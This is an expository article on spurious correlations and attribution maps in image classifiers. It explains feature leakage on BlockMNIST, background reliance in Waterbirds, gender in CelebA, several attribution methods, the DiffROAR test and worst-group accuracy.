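# Feature leakage and spurious correlations in image classifiers: BlockMNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA

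## What does it mean for a classifier to use an irrelevant feature?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. These examples don't indicate which part of the picture defines the label, so the network may rely on something that merely accompanied the label during training, such as the scenery behind an animal, a marker on an X-ray or a photographer's watermark. Researchers call such an association a spurious correlation. To see what a trained network relies on, they often draw an attribution map, which gives each pixel a score for how much it mattered to one prediction. These maps can also be wrong, and an error in the map is different from an error in the classifier.

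*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds, with most waterbirds placed over water. A network trained on it might label a waterbird on land as a landbird. The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that defines the label. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data without defining it. If the background influenced the prediction, the network has learned a shortcut and will fail on images where the usual pairing of bird and background doesn't hold.

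*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) builds each BlockMNIST image by stacking a handwritten 0 or 1 (the signal block) with a fixed line pattern that is the same for both classes (the null block). The network classifies 99.99% of test images correctly, but the attribution map for an image can highlight the null block along with the digit. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel of the null block to zero, the predictions stayed the same on almost every image. The map is therefore misleading, and a developer who trusted it would try to fix a network that works.

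### Three kinds of irrelevance

"Irrelevant" can mean that a feature carries no information about the label, or that it predicts the label in training but not in deployment. It can also mean that the model ignores the feature, even if an attribution map highlights it.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put the same object, a translucent watermark, into two of these roles. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and laid the watermark over some of the pictures. In one training set it covered 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it predicted the label. Another training set had it on half of each, which made it useless for telling them apart. They scored the networks by AUROC, the chance that a network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat (0.5 is guessing). Networks trained on the balanced data scored about 0.89 whether the watermark in the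 test pictures was balanced or split 80/20. Networks trained on the 80/20 data showed shortcut learning, as their score fell from 0.92 on new pictures with the same imbalance to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was evenly spread.

A good model can use a feature that carries no information about the label. If one pixel records a useful signal plus some disturbance, and another records only the disturbance, the second pixel alone can't help predict the label. But subtracting it from the first recovers the clean signal, so the best possible model uses both. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor, and point out that a balanced watermark lying across a dog could act as one. A feature can therefore be uninformative in the data and still be used by the model. The null block is convenient because it appears to be both uninformative and unused.

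If an attribution map highlights a feature that the model ignores, the map is wrong. Feature leakage is one such error, in which the map for one image highlights places where evidence for the label appears in other images but not in that one. In BlockMNIST, the digit can be at the top or the bottom and the null block fills the other position, so leakage can make the map highlight the null block.

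Two yes-or-no questions keep these situations apart.

| | The map highlights it | The map does not highlight it |
|---|---|---|
| **The prediction depends on it** | The digit in BlockMNIST; the water behind a landbird labelled "waterbird" | A patch that marked sheep in training and is missing from the test image |
| **The prediction does not depend on it** | The null block, in an ordinary network | The null block, in an adversarially trained network |

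The landbird over water comes from *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), which attributes the error to the water and prints a map beside the picture. The sheep come from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), in which the network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and then often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. The patch's absence caused the error, and a map of the test image cannot highlight something that is not in it. In the last cell, adversarial training means training on inputs with small alterations chosen to raise the model's loss. Shah and colleagues found that networks trained this way produce maps that do not highlight the null block.

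People who judge maps by eye tend to confuse whether the map is accurate with whether the network used the right feature. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) observes that when a map correctly highlights a shortcut the network has learned, a viewer may call the map bad because they expected a different one. It is just as easy to accept a map that highlights the bird when the network did not use the bird.

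### What average accuracy hides

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the network assigns a lower probability to the correct label. Every example has equal weight, so a rare kind of image has little effect on the result.

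To see what happens to rare images, researchers divide the data into groups. A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature; two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four. A minority group is one in which the usual correlation fails, such as waterbirds on land. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and the network classifies a fraction $\text{Acc}_g$ of it correctly, then

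$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,\text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports the Waterbirds training counts below. The accuracies are for two hypothetical networks, and the averages assume that the test data has the same mix of groups as the training data.

| Group | Training images | Share | Network A | Network B (reads only the background) |
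|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96% | 100% |
| **Average accuracy** | | | **97.2%** | **95.0%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | | **60%** | **0%** |

Network B doesn't use the bird at all, yet its average accuracy is only about two points lower than Network A's. Network A resembles networks trained in practice. For example, Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on Waterbirds with ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. This is why methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features are now typically scored by worst-group accuracy on test data, as Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) describe in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*.

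### How the maps are made

Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if someone has identified the suspect feature and labelled it in every test image. Attribution maps are appealing largely because they need only the network and one image. Six attribution methods recur in this literature. $S_c(x)$ is the score the network gives class $c$ for image $x$.

The input gradient is the simplest way to estimate how much each pixel matters to a classifier's score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight measures its pixel's importance. Near any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network's score $S_c$ for class $c$, and its weights are the derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x$ with respect to the pixels $x$. One backward pass through the network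 computes all of them. The resulting map shows each pixel's largest absolute derivative across the colour channels.

These maps look grainy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map, repeat this $n$ times and average:

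$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They saw little further change beyond about 50 noisy copies.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, compares the image with a baseline $x'$, usually a black picture. The method fades the baseline into the image along a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way:

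$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The pixel scores then sum exactly to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a classifier's score back through the network, one layer at a time, until it is spread over the input pixels (Bach, Binder and colleagues, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, 2015). Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a neuron has relevance 6 and its inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. Practical versions add small corrections for cases where the contributions sum to nearly zero.

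Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network produces feature maps, grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and weight each by the average gradient $\alpha_k^c$ of the class score with respect to it. They then add the weighted maps up and discard negative values:

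$$L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the VGG network, the result is a 14 × 14 grid stretched to the size of the picture. The stretched grid is blurry, so it can separate a bird from the sky but not a beak from an eye.

Occlusion measures how a classifier's output changes when part of the image is covered, so it needs no derivatives. To find out whether a network locates the object or just uses its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the network predict "tennis ball".

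### Sensitivity and contribution

Some of the six methods measure sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change to a pixel would change the score. Others measure contribution, which is how much of the score would be lost if the pixel's content were absent. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments. Capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The two measures rank the investments in opposite order, and both rankings are correct. The second investment has the higher sensitivity, since an extra dollar there returns \$10 rather than \$1.05. The first has the higher contribution, since it supplied \$105,000 of the final \$115,000.

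A network's gradient with respect to an input can be zero even when the output depends entirely on that input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients returns $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, because the slope is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second. Similarly, an image could contain so much water behind a bird that changing any single pixel of it would not affect the classifier's output, even though replacing all of the water would flip the label.

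The input gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. Integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion are meant to measure contribution, and Grad-CAM is closer to this second group because it multiplies a gradient by an activation. Contribution seems the better guide to reliance, but it depends on what counts as "absent". If the baseline is black, a black pixel always scores zero, so a contribution map will never highlight a black ball on a white background. Smilkov and colleagues note this problem for methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value.

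Per-pixel scores also have a limit that no choice of baseline removes. Ancona and colleagues tested whether the scores of a set of pixels add up to the change in output when the whole set is removed at once. They proved that no method they compared, including integrated gradients, a common form of LRP and single-pixel occlusion, can satisfy this for sets of every size unless the network behaves linearly. One score per pixel cannot record how pixels act together, as the thousands of pixels in a background do.

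### Changing only the suspect feature

The direct way to test whether a prediction depends on a feature is to change only that feature and run the network again. For the waterbird on land, this means pasting the same bird onto water. If the label switches to "waterbird", the prediction depended on the background. Zeroing the null block in BlockMNIST is the same kind of test.

It is hard to edit one feature and leave everything else alone. An edited picture may look unlike any of the training images, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score can drop for that reason alone. A changed prediction after a crude edit is therefore ambiguous. An unchanged prediction, as with the null block, is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the predicted label did not depend on the block's content, since the score behind the label may have shifted a little.

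Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, controlled for editing damage. They cut objects out of photographs in nine broad classes and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions were cut and pasted, so the difference in accuracy between them, the "BG-gap", reflects the class information in the background. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained on the nine-class data scored 96.3% on the original pictures, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random-class backgrounds. Comparing random-class backgrounds with the originals would put the background's effect at 20.7 points. The control reduces this to 14.3 points, which is still large.

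More recent networks also show the effect. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds at graded distances from the object's class. They measured distance by how much trained classifiers' representations of the object's class and the background's class differed. Accuracy fell in all 35 models, by roughly 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. The decline persisted when they controlled for the object's size and placement and for visible seams. But accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, which were more often human surroundings than natural ones.

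A performance gap between groups is weaker evidence than an intervention, because the groups contain different pictures. CounterAnimals is a set of natural photographs of animals against common and unusual backgrounds. CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions, do worse on the photographs with unusual backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that a gap remains after removing the backgrounds, so reliance on backgrounds cannot fully explain it. Perhaps animals in unusual places are also smaller or partly hidden. Waterbirds largely avoids this problem because the same bird can be pasted onto both backgrounds.

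In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, which is harder to isolate because it does not occupy a region that could be cut out. This is a problem for heatmaps too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that they make it hard to judge concepts that overlap in the image, such as background texture and colour cast. Editing a face to change its apparent gender will probably alter the hair as well, so if the predicted hair colour then changes, we can't tell which alteration caused it.

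## What is feature leakage, and how does BlockMNIST show it?

A gradient map indicates what a network used only if pixels with larger gradients mattered more to the prediction. People who read these maps usually assume this is true. Shah and colleagues tested this assumption, ranking pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted label's score. They chose the plain input gradient partly because many other attribution methods build on it. Its map also changes when random numbers replace the network's learned parameters, a basic check that several sharper-looking methods fail.

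With ordinary photographs, nobody knows which pixels a network used, so an attribution map can't be checked against a correct answer. Shah and colleagues therefore first ran an indirect test on real images, then built BlockMNIST so that they would know the correct answer in advance.

### The DiffROAR test

If a map ranks pixels correctly, a picture reduced to its highest-ranked pixels should be easier to classify than one reduced to its lowest-ranked pixels. DiffROAR measures the difference in five steps:

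1. Train a network on the original images and compute a gradient map for each image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient.
3. Make two copies of the dataset. In one, keep the top $k$ per cent of each image's pixels and set the rest to zero. In the other, keep the bottom $k$ per cent.
4. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
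5. Subtract one accuracy from the other:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A positive score supports the assumption, and a random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

The name comes from an older test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which evaluates only the top-ranked pixels. Both tests involve retraining because a network that has never seen a mostly blank image may fail on one regardless of which pixels remain. When Shah and colleagues skipped retraining, the results depended on the architecture. Ordinary ResNets still failed the test, but ordinary multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simpler networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, now passed.

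The full test used four datasets: SVHN (photographed house numbers), Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet-10 (80,000 photographs sorted into ten broad classes).

| Dataset | Network | Score after ordinary training | Score after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MLP | Positive | Positive, and roughly 10 to 30 points higher at $k$ = 10% |
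| Fashion MNIST | MLP | No better than a random ranking for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Positive |

The negative scores are surprising because they imply that the dark parts of the map are more trustworthy than the bright ones. But not every architecture produces them. With three other convolutional architectures and $k$ at 20%, ordinary training gave scores of roughly −5, 1 and 2 points, while adversarial training gave about 15. The gap between ordinary and adversarial training is therefore the more consistent result. It held when Shah and colleagues changed the retraining settings and when they took the gradient of the loss instead of the model's score. It widened when they allowed larger alterations during adversarial training.

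### What DiffROAR can't settle

DiffROAR shows whether some pixels are useful to a new network, which may not be the pixels the original network used. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this as the test's main limitation. They point to evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features, which makes it plausible that both networks use the same pixels but doesn't guarantee it in any one case. They also describe a dataset on which the test is useless, where every pixel is positive in one class and negative in the other. Any single pixel is then enough to predict the label, so every ranking scores zero, including a correct one.

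Another problem is that a retrained network can recognise a class from the outline of the removed pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which show where an attribution method removed pixels but contain none of the pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network trained on the full images. In DiffROAR this could raise the bottom-$k$ accuracy, because a map that correctly picks out a horse would leave a horse-shaped hole when the top pixels are removed. A good map might then score close to zero. Shah and colleagues got the same results when they filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but this doesn't change the outline of the removed area.

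The retrained network's accuracy also depends on whether the surviving pixels are scattered or bunched together. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted 90% of each picture in a bird dataset without consulting any attribution map. The retrained network classified 62% of the test pictures correctly when the deleted pixels were chosen at random, but only 5% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. They also found that blurring an attribution map usually improved its ROAR score, although blurring can't add information about the network.

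Song and colleagues didn't test DiffROAR, but a similar bias could affect it. If a ResNet's high-gradient pixels are more clustered than its low-gradient pixels, the top-$k$ pictures would be harder to classify for that reason alone, and the score would fall. Comparing with a random ranking wouldn't reveal this, because random pixels are equally scattered at both ends of the ranking. It's unclear how much of the negative score on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 comes from such effects. They seem less likely to explain the positive scores of adversarially trained networks. In the ImageNet-10 examples that Shah and colleagues show, the top-ranked pixels of those networks tend to trace a fruit or a monkey's face, so clustering should have lowered their scores.

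### A dataset with a known answer

The digits in BlockMNIST come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. The null block is the same size. Either block is equally likely to be on top, regardless of the label.

The layout imitates photographs, where objects appear in different places and their surroundings contain similar edges and strokes. Unlike with photographs, we know what a correct map should look like, because only the digit carries information about the label.

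Shah and colleagues trained an MLP and a ResNet-18 on these images, and the gradient maps of both highlighted the null block as well as the digit. They then measured the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fell in the null block, averaged over the test set. This share was much larger for ordinary networks than for adversarially trained ones.

The blanking test is stronger evidence than near-perfect accuracy that the networks ignored the null block. The line pattern is unrelated to the label, but its position shows which half of the image contains the digit, so a network could have used it to locate the digit and still been accurate. Removing the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks didn't need the pattern to locate the digit or for anything else.

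A gentler intervention supports the same conclusion. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) added a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. The output of an ordinary ResNet-18 changed less when the noise was on the letter.

Why, then, does the map highlight the null block? The explanation that Shah and colleagues propose is feature leakage. In half of the training images the digit sits at the bottom, so the network must be able to read a digit there, and the gradient reflects this even in images with the digit at the top. (The similar term "label leakage", which Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, in *Don't be fooled*, use, means something else: an explanation computed for a chosen class can make that class appear more likely than it is.)

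### Fixing the digit in place

If the leakage hypothesis is right, the gradient at the bottom of the image should fade when the digit never appears there during training, even though the null block looks the same as before. Shah and colleagues tested this with BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the upper half. Ordinary MLPs and ResNets trained on it produced gradient maps that highlighted the digit and not the null block. Both datasets contain the null block's line pattern and edges, so these can't be what causes the null block to be highlighted in BlockMNIST.

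Models trained on BlockMNIST-Top can barely read digits in the lower half of the image. When Shah and colleagues moved the digit there, test accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Convolutional networks such as ResNets apply the same filters everywhere in the picture, and people often assume that they recognise an object equally well wherever it lies. If they did, a ResNet trained on BlockMNIST-Top could also read digits at the bottom, and its gradients should leak as before. However, these networks can learn position from the edges of the image, and in BlockMNIST the digits always lie near an edge.

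This result also helps explain the maps. The network trained on BlockMNIST-Top can barely use a digit at the bottom, and its gradient there is faint. The network trained on BlockMNIST uses digits in both halves and has a strong gradient in both.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether the messy gradients were left over from the random weights with which training starts. On the four real datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and had no correlation with them, so the messiness comes from training itself.

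Leakage also occurs with digits other than 0 and 1. Whether the classes were 2 and 4, 3 and 7, or all ten digits separately, the gradient maps showed leakage when the digit could be in either half of the image and none when it was always at the top.

### Five other attribution methods

Shah and colleagues tested whether five other methods would produce better maps than the input gradient: SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), occlusion and guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values at every layer of the backward pass. They varied the amount of noise in SmoothGrad and the patch size in occlusion. On BlockMNIST, all five methods highlighted the null block when applied to ordinary networks. On BlockMNIST-Top, the highlighting disappeared, with one exception.

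LRP was the exception on ResNet-18, where it highlighted only the null block in some BlockMNIST images. It still highlighted the null block in BlockMNIST-Top, and also in an adversarially trained ResNet-18, where the other methods had stopped doing so. On MLPs, LRP behaved like the other methods. Feature leakage can't explain the BlockMNIST-Top result, because no training image had a digit in the lower half. Perhaps LRP's rules for passing relevance backwards don't suit the ResNet's structure. Shah and colleagues call the result surprising but don't explain it.

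It's less obvious why integrated gradients and occlusion should leak, since they are meant to measure contribution and the blanking test indicates that the null block as a whole contributes almost nothing to the label. One possible explanation is that contributions within the block cancel. Suppose the null block contained just two pixels, both with value 1, and the network multiplied one by 0.2 and the other by −0.2. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give them scores of 0.2 and −0.2. A map that shows only the size of each score would highlight both pixels, yet blanking the pair would change nothing. Occlusion with a small patch could have the same problem, because the patch covers only part of the line pattern and the remaining contributions may no longer cancel. Both methods also measure changes in the score behind a label, which can change without changing the label.

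### A proof for a simpler dataset

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified setting. Each input consists of $d$ blocks of numbers. One block among the first $d/2$, chosen at random, contains the signal, and every block contains a little noise:

$$x = [\eta g_1,\; \dots,\; y u^* + \eta g_j,\; \dots,\; \eta g_d], \qquad j \in \{1, \dots, d/2\}$$

The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and $u^*$ is a fixed pattern of length 1, so the signal is $u^*$ for one class and $-u^*$ for the other. Each $g_i$ is random noise of length at most 1, and $\eta$ is smaller than $1/(10d)$, which keeps the noise weak. Blocks in the second half never contain a signal.

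The network has one hidden layer with infinitely many units, which makes the outcome of training easier to describe. According to an earlier mathematical result, if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. Among all networks of a fixed overall size, this is the one whose lowest score for the correct label, across all inputs, is as high as possible.

Theorem 1 establishes that this dataset has a max-margin classifier with the following property. For every input, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ has the same length in every block that could have held the signal, and it is zero in the others:

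$$\|\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}\| = c > 0 \;\text{ for } i \le d/2, \qquad \|\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}\| = 0 \;\text{ for } i > d/2$$

The gradient therefore shows where a signal can appear, but not where it is in a particular input.

Shah and colleagues liken the second-half blocks to BlockMNIST's null block. An unoccupied block in the first half seems to be a closer match, because the null block also sits where a digit could have been. The second-half blocks are more like the lower half of BlockMNIST-Top.

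The theorem shows that one max-margin classifier has this property, but it doesn't rule out others with different gradients on the same dataset. It assumes an infinitely wide network and training that converges, and it doesn't apply to convolutional networks or networks with several hidden layers. It covers only the input gradient, so the leakage in the other five methods needs a separate explanation.

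A related proof makes the equal weighting more believable for networks of realistic size. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied a finite network with one hidden layer, trained for a finite number of steps. Each class in their data consists of several clusters, and all the cluster centres are at right angles to one another. They proved that the weights of every hidden unit come close to an average of one class's cluster centres. A network with a separate unit for each cluster would classify just as well and resist much larger perturbations, but gradient descent doesn't produce one unless the training labels also identify each input's cluster. Li and colleagues didn't examine attribution maps, and their data differ from those of Theorem 1. Their result is still relevant because the leak in the theorem comes from weighting all of a class's features equally.

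### Ten numbers worked through

The smallest useful case has ten blocks of one number each, no noise and $u^* = 1$. Every input is then a list of ten numbers, nine of them zero. The remaining one is among the first five and equals +1 or −1, which is also the label. For this dataset, the max-margin classifier in the proof needs only two distinct hidden units. With $s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$, its score is

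$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}}\left[\max\!\left(0, \frac{1+s}{\sqrt{12}}\right) - \max\!\left(0, \frac{1-s}{\sqrt{12}}\right)\right]$$

For $s$ between −1 and 1, this simplifies to $f(x) = s/\sqrt{24}$, or about $0.2\,s$. A positive score means label +1 and a negative score means label −1. The score depends on the first five numbers only through their sum, so it must have the same derivative with respect to each of them. (At exactly $s = 1$ the slope changes from 0.2 to 0.1, but it changes for all five at once.)

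The input whose third number is 1 has a score of 0.2, so the network correctly predicts +1. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Number changed | Gradient | Score after setting it to 0 | Score after subtracting 1 from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$, which holds the signal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_4$ or $x_5$, empty here | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Any of $x_6$ to $x_{10}$, always empty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

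The gradient column does not distinguish $x_3$ from $x_2$, although the prediction depends entirely on $x_3$. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes nothing because it was already zero, but subtracting 1 from it adds evidence for the opposite label and leaves neither label favored.

Shah and colleagues trained MLPs with 10,000 hidden units on this dataset and found the predicted pattern, with equal gradients on the first five numbers and none on the rest. A linear model necessarily shows the same pattern, since its gradient is identical for every input. An MLP's gradient could have followed the signal from one input to the next, but ordinary training didn't produce an MLP whose gradient did.

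Integrated gradients would score this example correctly. With a baseline of all zeros, it multiplies each gradient by the input value, so $x_2$ scores 0 and $x_3$ scores 0.2. But the empty positions in BlockMNIST contain a pattern of lines, so some of their pixels are nonzero and the method can give them nonzero scores.

### Why adversarial training removes the leak

Adversarial training does not reduce accuracy on BlockMNIST, and the ten-number example suggests why it removes the leak. Shah and colleagues trained an MLP to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every number. The summing network above would fail, because lowering each of the first five numbers by 0.35 drops their sum from 1 to −0.75 and flips the predicted label. Small changes add up when a network sums all five possible signal positions, so adversarial training has to produce a different solution.

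Shah and colleagues conjecture that it finds one in which each hidden unit responds to a single position and ignores small values there. Up to a constant factor, the score is

$$f(x) \propto \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\max(0,\, 3x_i - 1) - \max(0,\, -3x_i - 1)\big]$$

A number now affects the score only if it is larger than 1/3 or smaller than −1/3. For the input with $x_3 = 1$, the four empty positions are well between these thresholds, so their gradients are zero and the map highlights only $x_3$. The attack that fooled the summing network leaves 0.95 from the third position and subtracts 0.05 for each of the other four. The total is 0.75, so the label does not change.

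Nobody has proved that adversarial training produces this network, but Shah and colleagues found two of its properties in the trained MLPs. The hidden units that responded mainly to one position had the most influence on the output, and most units had a built-in threshold with the expected sign. The MLP's gradient also highlighted the occupied position, as the conjecture implies.

Srinivas and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Adversarial training and similar methods penalise a network for being sensitive to its input, whatever the direction of the change. The network can reduce this penalty without losing accuracy by becoming insensitive to a distractor, but it must stay sensitive to the digit to classify images correctly. In their experiment with the letter "A", the adversarially trained ResNet-18 was indeed far more robust to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit,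 than the ordinary one. They acknowledge that they can't rigorously prove that robust training works this way. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that adversarial training acts like a penalty known for pushing many values to zero, which would explain the large dark areas in these maps. This argument doesn't by itself explain which pixels stay bright, so it complements the account of Srinivas and colleagues.

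### What a gradient on an empty region means

The gradients of ordinary networks are calculated correctly. In the ten-number example, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ really is 0.2, because changing $x_2$ would change the score. A BlockMNIST network has to respond to a digit in either half, so a strong gradient in the null block may correctly indicate that a digit placed there would affect the prediction. Shah and colleagues discuss this counterfactual reading and grant that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but they object to how people use the maps. Someone who looks at an attribution map usually wants to know which parts of this image the network used, and will take a highlighted null block to mean that the line pattern was important.

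Under the counterfactual reading, a bright empty region suggests that evidence placed there would matter, but a dark one doesn't rule this out. An adversarially trained network also has to recognize digits in both halves, yet its gradient in the empty half is close to zero. In the conjectured network, changing $x_2$ from 0 to −1 cancels the evidence from $x_3$, as it does in the summing network. The gradient doesn't show this because it reflects only very small changes, which have no effect in the dead zone. The maps of adversarially trained networks are therefore better for locating the digit in a given image but worse for finding where else the network could have used one.

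Some later papers on reducing leakage treat it as a fault in what the network relies on. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) cites BlockMNIST as a case of networks treating irrelevant patterns as predictive, and presents a method for correcting them. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) uses the dataset to assess a model's reliance on irrelevant features. But the blanking test had already shown that the predictions of ordinary networks hardly depend on the null block. A method that darkens the null block in the map may make the network less sensitive to small changes there, which could be useful. Showing that it also reduces reliance would require a network whose predictions change when the null block is blanked, and training on BlockMNIST doesn't normally produce one.

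## How do Waterbirds and CelebA expose reliance on background and gender?

Ordinary networks ignore the null block in BlockMNIST, so that dataset can reveal errors in an attribution map but not a network's reliance on a spurious feature. Networks do use the spurious features in Waterbirds and CelebA, which are background and gender respectively. In both datasets the label and the spurious feature usually go together, and researchers score the network separately on images where they don't. Sagawa and colleagues built this correlation into Waterbirds but found it in existing photographs in CelebA, which makes the CelebA results harder to interpret.

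### How Waterbirds is built

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of photographs labeled with each bird's species and outline. Sagawa and colleagues classed seabirds (such as gulls, puffins and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

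In the training set, about 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

| Waterbirds training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |
| **Share that are waterbirds** | **1.6%** | **85.2%** |

The background-only classifier from the first section (Network B) classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, or 95%, but none of the 240 in the two minority groups. A classifier that always predicted "landbird" would get 77%. One that recognised every bird would score only five points higher than Network B.

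### Why the test set is balanced

Sagawa and colleagues used a different mix for the test set, with half of the birds in each class on land and half on water, though landbirds still outnumber waterbirds. They did this because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure accuracy precisely. If the 5,794 test images had the same mix as the training set, only about 68 would show a waterbird on land, and an accuracy of 64% measured on those images would have a standard error of about 6 points. On the balanced test set, they report a standard error of 1.9 points for a network with that accuracy.

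Balancing the test set distorts average accuracy, which is supposed to describe performance on data like the training data, but it doesn't distort worst-group accuracy. The background-only classifier would average 50% on the balanced test set, since half of the birds in each class have the wrong background. Sagawa and colleagues therefore measure accuracy in each group and weight the results by the groups' shares of the training set. With this weighting, the background-only classifier would again score 95%.

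*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports the plain test average instead of a reweighted one, because some of its experiments remove groups from the training data, and weights based on training shares would then make little sense. The hypothetical Network A from the first section has a reweighted average of 97.2%, but its plain average would be about 87%, assuming the test set has the same proportion of landbirds as the training set. Average accuracies from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

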